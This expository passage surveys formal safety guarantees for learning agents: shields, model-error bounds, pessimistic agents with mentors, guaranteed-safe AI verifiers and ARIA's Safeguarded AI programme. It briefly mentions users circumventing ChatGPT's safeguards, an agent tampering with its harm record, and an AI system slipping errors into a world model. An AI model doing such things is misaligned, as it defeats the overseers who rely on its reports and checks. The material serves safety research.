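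Designers of shields with learned models use the bound in reverse, dividing the total error they accept by the number of steps to get a limit on the error per step. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and the later RECREG method of Goodall and Belardinelli both do this. An accepted error of one percentage point over 100 steps gives a limit of 0.0001 per step. The same reasoning explains the limit of 0.000003 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Goodall and Belardinelli's work on continuous environments. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, here 0.00125. Over 20 steps this adds up to 2.5 percentage points, half the accepted error of 5 points. The other half allows for error from the limited number of simulations.

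The bound is often too pessimistic, because the two runs can separate only while the outcome is undecided. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a tighter bound that in effect replaces $H$ with the average number of steps before a run ends. If a delivery may take 100 steps but takes 20 on average, an error of 0.001 per step changes the risk by at most 2 percentage points instead of 10. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that the simple bound tends to 1 over long times, although the real difference is usually much smaller.

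For an unlimited horizon, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the expected number of steps until a run's outcome is certain. To show that this number is finite, they need the right transition graph and a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$. With $N$ states, including those of the automaton that tracks the requirement, any $N$ steps settle the outcome with probability at least $p_{\min}^N$, so the expected number is at most $N/p_{\min}^N$. For ten states and a $p_{\min}$ of 0.1, this bound is 100 billion steps. Runs in most environments settle much sooner, but someone has to show this for the environment in question.

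### Which errors the bound covers

The calculation doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, only on how wrong it is at each step.

| Error | Example | When the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate probability | *Short* has a fall risk of 3%, not 2% | The error is at most $\eta$ |
| Missing transition | *Long* can end in a fall after all | The omitted probability is at most $\eta$, and the number of steps is limited |
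| Missing state or feature | Wet ground is more slippery, but the model leaves out the weather | The error is at most $\eta$ in any weather |
| Changing environment | The robot's feet wear down | The error stays at or below $\eta$ |
| Adapting agents | Pedestrians learn that the robot always stops for them, and step out more often | The error is at most $\eta$ however they respond |

Finding $\eta$ is difficult. Engineers can estimate probabilities from data, and the confidence sets described earlier cover errors in those estimates. But the sets can omit a transition that is missing from the model, because intervals built on a wrong graph keep the chance of a fall on *Long* at exactly zero. If the true chance is 0.1% per trip, the risk of at least one fall over 100 trips is 9.5%.

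Gradual change is easier to handle if engineers know how fast it can happen, because they can then replace $H\eta$ with the sum of the errors at each step. If wear adds 0.00001 to the error at every step, the sum after 100 steps is about 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Data about other agents may stop being valid once the robot's own behaviour changes. Engineers can instead treat the other agent as an opponent, as Könighofer and colleagues did with the second drone, but the model must then include every move the opponent can make.

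A missing feature causes a different problem. Suppose the risk of a fall on *Short* is 1% when the ground is dry and 11% when it is wet, and that one day in ten is wet. The average risk is 2%. After 10,000 trips with 200 falls, the 95% interval runs from 1.73% to 2.29%, which contains neither true risk. More data would only narrow the interval. A robot that makes ten trips on a wet day has a 69% chance of falling at least once, but a model that omits wetness gives 18%.

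An engineer who suspects the weather matters could widen the interval to between 1% and 11%, which would make the guarantee valid again. But with a risk budget of 5%, the robot could then take *Short* only 45% of the time, even on dry days. With the weather in the model, it could take *Short* on every dry trip and 45% of wet ones. Widening the intervals also can't add a missing state. If the model has no state for a broken leg, an interval MDP can only vary the probabilities of the other outcomes.

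### What a wider set costs

Allowing for every possible omission from the model would rule out almost everything an agent could do. Suppose engineers assume that at every step, wherever the drone is, it may crash with probability up to 0.0005 in a way the model leaves out. Over 100 steps, this raises the risk of every policy by up to 4.9 percentage points. A shield with a limit of 5% would then block any action whose risk under the model is above about 0.1%. With an allowance of 0.001 per step, it would block every action, including hovering in place.

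An absolute shield would block everything if each action had a single imagined transition to a crash.

Knowing the transition graph reduces this drawback. A drone that moves one cell at a time can't hit a building 20 cells away on its next move, so engineers can exclude from the set any environment where that crash is possible. The set must still contain the real environment, as it must for the shields that Galesloot and colleagues build from logs.

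### When a coarse model is good enough

Engineers also introduce errors deliberately when they merge states to make a model smaller. The earlier condition for merging required identical costs and probabilities, but Bian and Abate allow small differences. They group the states so that no group contains both safe and unsafe ones. Two states in the same group may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in their probability of moving into any collection of groups. The smaller model uses one state to represent each group, and its risk over $k$ steps is within $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ of the true risk. The result is for Markov chains, which have no choice of actions, but Bian and Abate note that it extends to MDPs if the condition holds for every action.

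The paper's test case was a weather model with continuous humidity, which it divided into 1,000 intervals. The coarse model gave a 36.54% probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three days, while the exact value was 36.58%. The paper states an error margin of 0.3 percentage points, but its theorem for this grid supports only the wider margin of 0.6.

A weaker merging rule can hide a serious danger. Suppose a ledge has positions numbered from 0 to 100, and the risk of falling from position $k$ is $k$%. An engineer puts two positions in the same group whenever their risks differ by at most one percentage point. Position 0 joins position 1, position 1 joins position 2, and so on until the whole ledge is one group. If position 0 represents the group, the model assigns every position zero risk, but a robot that steps onto position 100 is certain to fall. Bian and Abate use a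 similar construction to show that, under a definition from earlier research, two starting states can count as similar even though their risks after two steps differ by 100 percentage points. Their own condition rules this out because it compares every pair of states in a group, not just neighbours.

A safer way to merge dissimilar states is to keep the full range of their probabilities and plan for the worst case in that range. This gives a valid upper bound on the risk of any policy that treats the merged states alike. For the ledge, the bound would be 100%, so the engineer would at least know to divide the ledge more finely.

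### When the agent cannot see the state

A shield needs correct information about the agent's state. Suppose a car's vision system misclassifies one pedestrian in a hundred as a shadow. In those cases, the shield receives "clear road" as the state and lets the car drive on, because doing so is safe in its model. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep a system out of states marked as collisions but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

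The risk of this error could remain at 1% even if the camera takes ten pictures, because a dark coat that causes the error in one picture may cause it in all ten. If the mistakes were independent, taking ten pictures would make the error almost impossible.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and it has to choose actions based on its past observations and actions. If it knows all the probabilities in the model, it can compute a belief, which is a probability for each state it may be in. Even a small POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs.

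*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when there is no fixed limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also covers problems where success means avoiding certain states. With a fully observable MDP, a planner can answer these questions in polynomial time.

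*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that the problem is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing. Such an agent's plan is a sequence of actions, so a program can try all sequences of length one, then all of length two, and so on. The program eventually finds a good enough sequence if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no general rule can determine when to stop it.

Some guarantees are still possible. With a deadline, there are finitely many plans to check, although four actions and 100 steps already give about $10^{60}$ action sequences. Computing the risk of a given finite-memory policy in a known POMDP is a routine calculation. Whether an agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty is also decidable, though deciding it can take exponential time.

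### Shields that track every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this last fact to build an absolute shield. The shield keeps a list of all states the agent could currently be in. After each action and observation, a program works out the new list from the transition graph and removes states that don't fit the observation. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever list results.

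Suppose a robot in fog could be in either of two cells. One has a cliff to the east, and the other has a cliff to the west. The shield blocks both directions, although only one is actually dangerous. It allows the robot to go north if that is safe from both cells, or to scan its surroundings to work out which cell it is in.

The method assumes that the engineers know the following:

- all the states, and those in which the agent may start
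- every transition that can happen, but not its probability
- which observations are possible in each state

For requirements that only involve avoiding unsafe states, the model may contain transitions that never happen in reality, but it must include every real one. The sentence introducing this theorem states the condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct. If the agent must also reach a goal, the transition graph has to be exact, because the agent could enter a dead end if the model wrongly includes a way out. The agent must also keep trying every allowed action to be guaranteed to reach the goal eventually, and the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

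Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid problems with obstacles, moving robots or limited vision, and computed each shield within a few minutes. An unshielded learner violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded learner never violated it. Turning the shield off suddenly during training led to 1,867 violations, compared with 27 when it was phased out gradually. Giving an unshielded learner the list of possible states didn't make it safe.

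The shield could also help an agent reach its goal. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. When the agent had to escape a faster robot in another problem, choosing at random with the shield got it to the exit only 8% of the time. The models in these tests were correct, so the absence of violations confirms the theorem but does not test the assumption that the graph is correct. If the graph is wrong, a shielded agent may violate its requirement, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also notes.

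The shield doesn't solve the problem of the pedestrian and the shadow. If the model leaves out the camera's mistake, the list of possible states contains only "clear road" and the car drives on. If the model includes it, a pedestrian may be present whenever the camera reports a clear road, so an absolute shield won't let the car move. The car then needs a shield that takes probabilities into account in order to drive at all.

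*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a compromise in which the shield bases its decision on a set of likely states instead of a single label. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of labels, from about a thousand for ten labels to about a billion for 30. The method still assumes that engineers can model the safety-relevant part of the environment.

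### Whether such guarantees are empty

Könighofer and colleagues, who develop shields themselves, stress that a safety guarantee is always relative to the model. A sceptic can call such guarantees empty, because anyone can compute a risk of zero by leaving the dangers out of the model. But a model puts the assumptions in writing, so other people can test them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues add that engineers often have only rough estimates of probabilities but know much better which transitions are possible.

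How convincing a safety guarantee is depends on the assumption behind it. An engineer may be able to show from physics that a light wind can't push a drone more than one cell. But a margin of one percentage point over 100 steps requires every probability to be accurate to within 0.0001, and showing that would take an enormous number of samples. No number of samples can show that a model includes every relevant feature.

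The objection is therefore fair when engineers quote a risk of 1% without saying how wrong the model could be. If they also state $\eta$, others can test the claim. After an accident, investigators can also compare the recorded transitions with the model to find out which assumption failed. A learner trained with penalties depends just as much on the real environment resembling the one it trained in, but its designers have no list of the differences that would make it unsafe.

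### Checking the model while the agent runs

Engineers can discover such a failure before it causes an accident. The simplest check is to compare each observed transition with the transition graph. If a drone moves two cells when the model allows only one, the model is wrong. When states are hidden, the equivalent warning is an empty list of possible states, which means that nothing in the model explains the observations.

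Detecting a wrong probability takes longer. Suppose the model gives the wind a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course on each move, and a program raises an alarm if this happens at least 12 times in 100 moves. If the model is correct, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4%. If the true probability is 15%, the program raises the alarm in 84% of tests. More frequent testing finds changes sooner but produces more false alarms.

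Comparing groups of data can reveal a missing feature. In the example with wet and dry ground, the overall rate of falls matched the model. But suppose a fleet of robots makes 100 trips on *Short* every day. The model predicts eight or more falls on fewer than one day in 1,000. On a wet day, the chance of that many falls is about 87%, so the first few wet days would show that the model is missing something.

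Rare dangers are much harder to detect this way. Bian and Abate consider an observer who watches a single run and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it. If the models differ by at most 0.001 per step, even the best observer guesses correctly less than 55% of the time after 100 steps. In their leak example, the only sign of the difference is the accident. Engineers therefore need to monitor harmless events that have the same cause, such as small slips before a fall.

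The system must also have a safe way to respond to an alarm. A slow car can usually brake, but a drone in stronger wind than expected may not be able to land safely, and its engineers can no longer rely on the model to predict whether it can.

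## World models for general-purpose AI systems

Engineers can monitor a drone for signs that its model is wrong because they were able to write that model. For an AI agent that answers emails, runs code on other people's computers and talks to customers, nobody has a list of its environment's states, let alone the probabilities of moving between them. Either a guarantee for such an agent has to hold in a much wider class of environments, or somebody has to build a model that covers software, networks and people.

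### Environments that never repeat

Methods that estimate probabilities from counts need the agent to visit the same state many times, which an agent that handles emails hardly ever does. Treating the complete history of messages as the state would technically make the environment an MDP, but a complete history never recurs, so the agent would have at most one sample for each state.

Theorists instead let the next observation and reward depend on everything that has happened so far. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers all such environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. In one such environment, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly says whether the number of the current time step is prime. No finite-state MDP can describe this environment, because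 the pattern of primes never starts to repeat.

This class includes the small environments in which one of $k$ actions is safe and the rest are fatal, so nobody can guarantee that the agent survives its first action. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent's long-run prospects are even worse.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. As in PAC-MDP theory, both values are measured from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap can count as optimal. Even this modest requirement is enough to lead the agent to disaster.

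The theorem scales values so that 1 means the highest possible reward forever. It assumes that nothing the agent does in the real environment brings its value arbitrarily close to 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation where following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability.

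To see why, suppose the agent has pulled a certain lever ten times and never pulls it again. Now imagine a second computable environment that behaves identically until the eleventh pull and then gives the highest reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments as long as it leaves the lever alone, but doing so is far from optimal in the second. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must therefore pull the lever again. The same argument applies after any number of pulls, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often.

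If each pull has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps pulling is certain to be destroyed eventually, just as a robot that keeps taking *Short* is certain to fall. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but an agent with this guarantee would have to test it.

The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. They accept that this description doesn't suit a program that only plays chess. The theorem also gives no time limit. The agent may pull the lever less and less often, so an engineer can learn little from the theorem about whether the agent will last five years.

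An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee of optimality. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action has a 50% chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward explores at first. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates a chance of just under 1% that the action will ever give a reward, and it never tries again. If the rewards start at step 101, the agent never receives them. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

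### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the goal of optimality with that of doing at least as well as a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a belief about which of many world models is true. At each step, it takes the most plausible models until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, and calls this set $\mathcal M^\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them, given the history $h$:

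$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h).$$

Suppose an agent that manages a server considers deleting some old files. It is 97% sure that this would only free space, but it assigns a 3% chance that the server depends on the files and would never work again without them. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent ignores the second possibility and deletes the files. With $\beta=0.98$, it has to include that possibility, so it leaves them alone.

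Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new by itself, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose. It samples a world model and a mentor policy from its beliefs and computes how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor picks the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

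Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the weight of this copy in the agent's initial belief, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Until $E$ happens, the agent's data fit the true model $\mu$ and its copy $\mu_E$ equally well. As long as the copy is in $\mathcal M^\beta$, an action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe $E$, or even to have thought of it.

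The theorem doesn't require the environment to be an MDP, or the agent to be able to return to earlier states. It does assume the following:

- The true environment is one of countably many models in the agent's initial belief and has a positive weight.
- The belief also includes the copy $\mu_E$. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and consider only events that a program can recognise within similar limits.
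- The rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive number.
- The mentor's policy is one of countably many that the agent considers possible.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. If the mentor first acts alone for a while and the data raise that weight to 1%, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 is enough. The agent's behaviour is not computable in general, and Cohen and Hutter say that computing it is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

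The mentor has to supply the exploration, a minimum level of performance and a record of what is normal. It doesn't have to recognise danger, but it must not cause disasters itself, because the theorem makes an exception for events that the mentor's actions trigger. Harmless new events also count as unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent may wait for the mentor to use a new program first.

The exception for the mentor matters because the agent can bring an event close and the mentor can then cause it, even if the mentor would rarely have caused it alone. In another of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives more reward. The agent learns to favour heads, so an observer who sees only the choices will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that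 sure. For $\beta$ close to 1, the safety theorem implies that the agent probably doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably does.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The pessimistic agent's models are internal, and nobody can inspect them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing the assumptions down. It uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that do this, each with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves a bound on the chance that the system breaks the specification in that model.

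They argue that testing can't replace this, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good test record has limited value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of safe driving probably put a car's failure rate below one per million miles, but the 95% confidence limit is about three per million, and even that may no longer hold if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

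The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels for the world model resemble assumptions that smaller systems already rely on:

| Level | World model | Similar assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A learner observes rewards and costs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A simulator gives samples but no readable probabilities |
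| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models made by people | Engineers estimate probabilities from data |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers supply the full or safety-relevant model |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A coarse model covers everything that can really happen |
| 5 | None, because the requirement must hold in every possible world | The environment is some MDP, or not even that |

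Level 5 would give the strongest guarantee with the fewest assumptions, but few requirements can be guaranteed at that level. No agent can ensure a good outcome in every environment, by the earlier argument about the first action. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that an agent never sends a message of more than 1,000 characters, but not that the agent's messages never harm a reader.

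Specifications fall into eight levels. Level 0 has no specification, which leaves a learner with only its reward. At Level 1 people judge the system's behaviour by intuition, and at Level 2 an AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. In both cases, the system is like a learner that depends on an observed cost signal. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, similar to a marked set of unsafe states. Level 4 uses neural networks to recognise the concepts in the rules, so it has the same weakness as a shield that relies on a camera to recognise pedestrians. At Level 5, AI assembles the rules from parts that people have checked, which is like having engineers review a set of unsafe states piece by piece. Level 6 would mark the unsafe states for every important kind of harm by hand. Level 7 would express everything people want in every situation, which amounts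 to knowing the complete reward function.

For the verifier, Level 0 gives no guarantee, and Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from informal trials to programs that search for inputs that cause failures. These tests resemble the test trips on *Short*, but they usually give no confidence level because they are not a random sample of the inputs the system will face. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input eventually, like learning methods that are safe only in the limit. Level 8 adds a bound after a finite time, as a PAC guarantee does. Level 9 gives a guaranteed upper bound on the risk, as interval iteration does for a known MDP. At Level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to check, like the one for the icy slope. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8 for strong guarantees, but even a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator would guarantee little about the real world.

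### Bounding harm when many models fit the data

A Level 2 world model is a distribution over theories, and only one of them may be right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a verifier could still bound the risk of an action without knowing which theory is right. Averaging the theories' risk estimates can hide a danger that only the right theory predicts. Using the highest estimate is safe if one of the theories is right, but that estimate may come from a theory that fits the data badly.

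Their solution is to listen to the most worried member who is still plausible. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the remaining set $I^\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

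$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i),$$

provided that

$$\alpha<\delta\times(\text{prior probability of the true theory}).$$

A theory's prior is its probability before any data arrive. The condition requires that the true theory be among the candidates and that somebody know a lower bound on its prior. Given these assumptions, the data don't have to be independent samples, and the environment can be of any kind the theories describe.

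Suppose an agent wants to run a script on a customer's server, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The script is compatible | 90% | 1% |
| The server is overloaded | 9% | 5% |
| The script overwrites live data | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 2%. With $\alpha=0.05$, the verifier drops the third theory and reports a bound of 5%. But if the true theory's prior may be as low as 10%, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.005. The verifier then keeps the third theory, and the bound rises to 60%. With a million theories with equal priors, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00000005, so the verifier could drop only theories that the data had almost completely ruled out.

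Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. Given enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm gives an upper bound on the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

They tested both bounds on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever gave a random reward whose average depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent could pull up to 25 levers per episode, and a filter blocked any pull whose estimated risk was too high. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the filter blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, and when $\alpha$ was close to one, explosions were frequent. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below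 about 0.00005.

The bound also applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole episode can be much larger, as with shields that check each step. Even with a filter that used the true theory, the agent often died when the filter allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%.

Bengio and colleagues list several remaining problems, including how to compute the posteriors and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. Another problem is that data about harm come from a recording process. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that the system has recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the verifier probably keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the record if the specification counts tampering as harm.

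### Objections to modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer in part that the model can include its own uncertainty, because if the error per step has a known limit, a weaker guarantee still holds over many steps. That works for a drone in a measured wind, but nobody has such a limit for how a market or an online community will react to an AI system.

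They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a successful plan requires predicting the results of one course of action, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read. In some domains, however, the world is simpler than good behaviour in it. Their example is chess, whose rules are much simpler than a good strategy.

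People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as an absolute shield treats the environment as an opponent. But if the set includes every way a customer could react to an email, some of those reactions will be dangerous, so an absolute guarantee rules out sending any email. Engineers therefore have to exclude some reactions, and they can't derive that choice from physics.

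Specifications also have gaps. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may fail once a system optimises for it. For instance, an agent required to keep complaints low could make it harder to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal, and that a specification can be deliberately stricter than necessary.

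Proofs also don't cover what the model leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not include. Proponents would extend the proofs to the hardware, monitor the model while the system runs, and keep a trustworthy backup controller. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof has to cover.

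The most practical answer is to start with narrow tasks. Translating a program into another language requires a model of the program's permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do. Developers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce certain known pathogens. Proving that it will not produce any dangerous sequence is much harder, because the model must then predict which molecules cause disease. Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious example, an AI system that stabilises the climate, requires a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

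AI systems could help to write the models, specifications and proofs. A short program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it, but no such program can check whether the model describes the world correctly. If an AI system put an error into the model, by mistake or otherwise, the proof would not reveal it, and a person or a test would have to find it.

### What ARIA is funding

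The main public attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple led it at first. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

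The plan has since changed. ARIA (2025) stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the necessary capabilities soon. Ammann, the current programme director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million was moved from machine learning to tools for building models and checking proofs. She also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

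The programme now begins with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It reviews further proposals quarterly, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that the approach can work. Its formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Those proofs covered software, whose possible states follow from its code, and the effort of writing them grew steeply with system size. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort, but says this depends on how reliable AI systems are. She also notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and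 assumptions, which people still have to review.

Energy grids, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

Developers of the most advanced AI systems publish a different kind of assurance. OpenAI (2026), for example, released a framework explaining how its safety and security practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Researchers are also discussing whether developers should present safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a proof about a world model, but can also rely on test results.
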